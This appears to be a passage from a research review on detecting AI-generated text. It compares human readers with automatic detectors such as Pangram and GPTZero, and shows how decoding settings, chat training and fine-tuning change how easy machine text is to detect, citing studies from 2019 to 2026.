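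People did better when they practised longer and had a reason to try. In *Real or Fake Text?*, players found the exact sentence where machine text began 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. Students who received extra credit just for taking part did not improve as they played. A second group did improve after receiving a detailed guide to language models' errors and extra credit that depended on their points, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive. Players who blamed bad grammar scored worst, while those who pointed to irrelevance, contradiction or failures of common sense scored best. This fits the view that people detect GPT-2 text through errors of meaning.

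Feedback also seems to help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who learned immediately whether each answer was right became significantly more accurate on texts from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Those without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

The best human results come from people who often use chatbots for writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them written by recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. In the first round, four people who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and 51.7% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five frequent users flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and 4.0% of the human ones, without training or feedback. Across 300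 articles in five rounds, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

The five readers' explanations also qualify what Ippolito and colleagues said about word frequencies. Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of explanations, and the readers named particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". People who did not use chatbots also looked at vocabulary, but they took any fancy or rare word as a sign of a machine. Readers can therefore learn to notice a skew in word choice if they have seen enough of a model's writing. In the first three rounds, the models generated the articles at a temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token and so truncates more severely than top-k sampling with k = 40. The five readers caught nearly all of these articles. However, the models differed from GPT-2 in many other ways, so this result does not show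 how much the decoding method mattered.

Russell and colleagues selected their five readers for skill. They found one person who did almost perfectly, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. The group's near-perfect score came from combining the five readers' votes. Individually, they caught between 59% and 97% of the machine articles over all rounds, and one caught none in the last round, when the model had instructions to avoid known signs of machine writing.

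### Whether the gap between people and machines has widened

Ippolito and colleagues expected the gap between people and detectors to keep growing as researchers trained larger detectors on more data, and they saw no clear way to improve human performance. The fairest way to test this forecast is to give people and detectors the same texts.

In *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) compared detectors with people on passages from the RoFT game. After training on the task, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, found the exact switch to machine text in 46% to 50% of passages, while people had found it in 22.6%. The detector had the advantage of seeing all ten sentences at once. Training also mattered, since GPT-4, given only a written description of the task, scored 6.4%.

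Other comparisons show a smaller gap or none. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers and detectors on academic texts. According to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, both did only slightly better than chance, with the lecturers identifying 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In Russell and colleagues' study, the five-person vote caught 99.3% of machine articles without flagging any human ones. The best detector, a commercial program called Pangram, also caught 99.3% in its stronger setting but flagged 2.7% of human articles. The other detectors did worse than the vote. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human suspicion with automatic checks on survey answers and found that the checks also flagged 80% of the participants whom readers suspected. It attributes the readers' success mainly to how rarely people who use chatbots in surveys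 try to hide it.

Ordinary readers have not become better at detecting AI text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell news written by any of six language models from news written by humans. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that readers correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of fake AI-written news but only 44.6% of true AI-written news. This fits the earlier finding that people rely on errors of meaning, so they have few clues when a text is accurate.

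Machines have become much better at detecting AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detection on about 36,000 documents averaging around 750 words. Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. Gemini had no special training for the task and used a simple prompt. On a smaller sample, general-purpose models' accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. One author works for Pangram's maker, but the general-purpose models' results support the same conclusion.

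Detectors still do much worse when AI has rewritten a person's text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 26.5% to 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field.

The forecast has therefore been right about ordinary readers, who still score near chance while the best detectors make very few errors on text written entirely by AI. It was wrong about frequent chatbot users in early 2025, when a vote among five of them matched the best detector. Desai and colleagues did not test human readers, so their results don't show whether such a group could match the detectors of late 2026.

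## What OpenAI and later researchers found when they tested the result

In the report that accompanied the full GPT-2 in November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues cited the first version of the paper for its finding that people have the most trouble detecting top-k text. They added that this "runs counter to the trend that we see with automatic detection systems". They could compare the finding with OpenAI's own results, because OpenAI had just built a detector from RoBERTa and tested it on all three decoding strategies.

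The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the 1.5B model. Solaiman and colleagues trained a separate copy on each combination of GPT-2 version and decoding strategy, then tested every copy on all the combinations. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the 774M version, the one Ippolito and colleagues used:

| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
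| Top-k | 99.3 | 77.8 | 50.6 |
| Nucleus | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Untruncated | 81.1 | 87.4 | 98.2 |

The scores are higher than BERT's partly because the texts were 510 tokens long instead of 192. The nucleus samples also differed, because OpenAI drew p at random between 0.8 and 1.0 for each, so about four in five were more heavily truncated than at the paper's p = 0.96. Even so, when detectors were trained and tested on the same strategy, top-k text was again the easiest to detect, and training on nucleus text again gave the best results across strategies. Solaiman and colleagues report that nucleus text was the hardest to classify. At 774M, detectors scored only 0.3 points lower on it than on untruncated text, but on the 1.5B model's output they reached 99.1% on top-k text and 96.0% on nucleus text.

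OpenAI's figures also support the explanation that a badly placed cut-off caused most of the false alarms from the paper's top-k detector. OpenAI's detector was 99.3% accurate on an even mix of human and top-k text, so it wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of the human texts, while the paper's BERT detector wrongly flagged about a quarter. On an even mix of human and untruncated text, OpenAI's detector was 50.6% accurate, so it caught at most 2.6% of the untruncated text.

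OpenAI disagreed with Zellers and colleagues' claim that the best detector of a generator's text is the generator itself. RoBERTa, which cannot generate text the way GPT-2 does, consistently outperformed a GPT-2 of the same size trained for detection. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa has an advantage because it reads in both directions. RoBERTa's accuracy passed 90% at about 70 English words.

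OpenAI nevertheless judged 95% "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and recommended combining detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata about how a text reached a website, such as how long its author took to write it or how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues supported this advice with a theoretical argument that a good enough model would reproduce the distribution of human text, so no detector that looked only at the words could succeed. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew.

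Later accounts of the staged release are divided. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, wrote that it had provoked debate but that some people still recommended the approach. She also noted its weakness, which showed when Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages and the weights leaked after 12 days. Since GPT-2, developers had more often closed or limited access to their language models, and detection tools had fallen behind as the models improved. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, one of the 2019 report's authors, who compared the decision to a financial bet in which someone is right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. In 2026 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared the episode with Anthropic's decision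 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, and described the evidence for caution as stronger in the newer case because Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

### Tests on newer models and more decoding settings

Ippolito and Callison-Burch studied automatic detection again with Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) in *RAID*, a benchmark of over six million generated texts. It covers 11 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. The team tested 12 existing detectors and set each one's cut-off so that it flagged 5% of human texts as machine-generated, though one detector could not reach that rate.

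RAID compared untruncated sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and is therefore the most severe truncation possible. Detectors did substantially better on greedy text, across models and kinds of writing. RAID credits this finding to the 2020 paper, but Ippolito and colleagues had not tested greedy decoding, so the result extends theirs. Human players of the game in *Real or Fake Text?* scored lowest on greedy text. Both studies used the 1.5B GPT-2, so together they support the trade-off under greedy decoding, though the detectors and players did not judge the same passages.

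RAID also included a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It reduced detection by up to 38 percentage points, with greedy decoding as well as with sampling. This complicates the explanation that truncation makes text easier to detect, because even text made only of top-ranked tokens can become harder to detect if the penalty changes the ranking first.

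A detector built for one generation of models often failed on another. The larger of OpenAI's two GPT-2 detectors caught 96.3% of GPT-2 text but only 33.8% of GPT-4 text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 97.1% of GPT-4 text but only 38.8% of GPT-2 text. OpenAI had expected stronger models to be harder to detect. This was true for its own detector but not for GPTZero, which was designed with newer models in mind.

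In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's detector on a set of RAID texts, some of which had been altered to mislead detectors, and measured an AUC of 0.60. They raised their own detector's AUC on that set from 0.84 to 0.98 by training it on altered texts and on text generated with varied decoding settings. But the same training lowered its AUC from 0.85 to 0.81 on text from versions of GPT-4o not in its training data.

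Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) made the most detailed study of decoding, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They took 2,000 human texts from RAID and generated a counterpart to each with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, under 37 decoding settings. One of their detectors was Binoculars, which needs no training examples. It measures how unlikely a text is according to one language model and divides this by how unlikely a second model's predictions are according to the first. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The table gives some of their results, with the average perplexity of each kind of text. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3.

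| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 11.1 | 0.92 |
| Top-k, k = 1000 | 73.7 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.07 |

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one token is 100 times as likely as another, a temperature of 1.1 reduces the ratio to about 66. The change is small for any one token, but there are tens of thousands of unlikely tokens in the tail, and together they gain a good deal of probability.

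An AUC of 0.02 means that in 98 of 100 pairs Binoculars scored the human text as more machine-like than the machine text, so its scores still separated the two, but in the wrong order. Binoculars rates less surprising text as more machine-like, and at this temperature Llama's text was far more surprising than the human text. The normal cut-off would label almost all of this machine text human, but Dubois and colleagues point out that a second cut-off, for suspiciously surprising text, can repair this kind of reversal. The figure of 0.64 at k = 1000 is a more serious failure, because there the scores for human and machine text overlap.

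Dubois and colleagues also trained RoBERTa classifiers, which learn from examples and need no assumption about which kind of text is more surprising. A classifier trained on a mixture of all the machine settings was at least 95% accurate on each. But average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the BBC articles among the human texts with news from another source.

Among the classifiers trained on a single kind of decoding, the one trained on untruncated text transferred best, with at least 87% accuracy on every other kind. For GPT-2, training on nucleus text had worked best, both in the paper and in OpenAI's tests, so that advantage does not hold for every model.

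Dubois and colleagues used no human raters. They describe text generated at high temperatures as often nonsensical, with grammatical errors and changes of language, so readers would probably notice it. Binoculars could still detect text fairly well at the settings whose vocabulary came closest to human diversity, such as k = 100.

A study from August 2026 explains why wider sampling weakens such detectors. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, looked at how much a text's token probabilities fluctuate, as well as at their average. People occasionally choose a very improbable word, which makes the log-probability drop sharply at that point. If a share γ of the tokens comes from the tail, the gap between tail and ordinary tokens contributes this much to the variance:

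γ(1 − γ) × (μ_tail − μ_head)²

Here μ_tail and μ_head are the average log-probabilities of the two groups. If they are −7 and −1, the contribution is 3.24 for a person who uses tail tokens 10% of the time and 0.71 for a truncated model whose tokens fall in the tail 2% of the time. Truncated text can still contain tail tokens because the model that scores the text may draw the boundary in a different place from the model that wrote it. Widening the sampling raises the machine's share of tail tokens and narrows the gap.

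Luo and colleagues confirmed the decline on text from Llama 2. Every method they compared lost accuracy as k, p or temperature rose, but those that measured fluctuation lost it more slowly. Above a temperature of 1.2, machine text could fluctuate more than human text, reversing the scores as in the Binoculars experiment. Luo and colleagues didn't test human readers either, and each of their test sets had only 150 human and 150 machine texts.

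### Whether chat training has the same effect as truncation

GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to continue text. Developers train today's chatbots further on instructions and on answers that people prefer, which may narrow the choice of words before any decoding strategy is applied. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this narrowing with a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. A model that divides its probability equally among 20 tokens has a branching factor of 20. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 19, the factor falls to about 1.9. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which builds on that work, this training sharply concentrates probability early in a response, and the output then depends less on the decoding strategy. Untruncated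 sampling from a chat model could therefore leave much the same trace as top-k sampling from a base model.

Some of RAID's results fit this idea. The benchmark includes base and chat versions of three models, which it tests with 12 detectors. The chat version was easier to detect in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Its text was also more predictable. For Mistral's model, perplexity under a Llama model was 7.7 for the base version and 4.3 for the chat version, compared with 9.1 for human text. However, the two versions received differently worded prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

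Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave base models and their chat versions the same human-written openings from essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations similar in length to the human one and removed incoherent base-model text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

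That is a very large effect, but narrower word choice is only one possible cause. Chat training also produces polished phrasing, hedging and a regular structure, which a detector could learn to recognise even if the model chose among many words at each step. Commercial detectors may also do badly on base models because their makers trained them mainly on chatbot output. Fast-DetectGPT was the one exception among the detectors compared, although it measures predictability most directly and should have responded to any narrowing. This is weak evidence against the narrowing explanation, because Fast-DetectGPT also flagged too many human texts. Anand and colleagues conclude that their comparison does not identify the mechanism.

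The evidence about human readers is still less certain. Studies have found that ordinary readers are poor at recognizing chatbot text and that frequent chatbot users are very good at it, but those studies did not compare base and chat versions of the same model. Anand and colleagues did not ask people to judge their texts, so nobody knows whether readers would have noticed the base-model passages that Pangram missed.

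Independent testing shows that ordinary chatbot text is still easy for the best detectors to identify. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 new texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither program made a mistake. With samples of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the human texts had been public since 2024, so the detectors' makers could have used them in training. Still, OpenAI expected detection to become harder with each larger model, and that has not held for the ordinary output of these models, which are far more capable than GPT-2.

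### Text that is hard for both people and detectors

The trade-off concerns different ways of sampling from one model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of human writing, changes the model's probabilities themselves and can make text harder for both people and machines to detect. OpenAI's 2019 report already contained signs of this. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuned GPT-2 text tended to seem more human to readers and that Grover detected much less of it, but the report did not directly compare human and machine detection on the same passages.

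Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested people and detectors on the same kind of fine-tuned text. They collected 11,000 tweets on contested subjects such as Brexit and climate change, all from before March 2022, and had language models write tweets on the same topics with the same stance. One model was GPT-4o in its ordinary form, and another was GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 unrelated tweets. They recruited 250 people on Mechanical Turk to judge the results:

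| Reader or detector | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |

Fine-tuning made the tweets harder for both people and detectors to identify, whereas the trade-off would predict that one of them would do better. Short texts are always harder to detect, but GPTZero had done well on the ordinary model's tweets. Fine-tuning had removed many of the obvious differences from human tweets, such as the ordinary model's heavy use of emojis.

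The last row shows that the fine-tuned text still differed from human writing, but the difference was hard to use because a classifier needed examples from a model fine-tuned in a similar way. A classifier trained on the ordinary model's tweets scored 50.5%, while one trained on the output of a GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 tweets instead of 2,000 scored 69.4%. A website would not know how an unknown sender had fine-tuned the model, and would have no labelled samples of its output.

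Longer and more literary text can also escape detectors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave three chatbots the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors and had each version write one passage. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

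The writers strongly preferred human work to the ordinary chatbots' passages. When the chatbots were fine-tuned, the writers chose the machine passage for quality an estimated 58% of the time and for fidelity to the author's style 74% of the time. For general readers the figures were 70% and 80%. Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbots' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero flagged 91% of the ordinary passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Both results for fine-tuned text are imprecise because they come from only 30 passages. Pangram's 3% is a single passage, and its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%.

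The readers chose which passage was better, so the study does not measure whether they could tell that a machine had written the fine-tuned text. Its results for the ordinary chatbots still differ from those of Ippolito and colleagues in 2020, who found that classifiers used signs that readers overlooked. The more likely Pangram rated a passage to be machine-written, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for part of this link. The detector and the trained writers therefore seem to have responded partly to the same signs. Fine-tuning greatly weakened the link between the detector's scores and the writers' choices.
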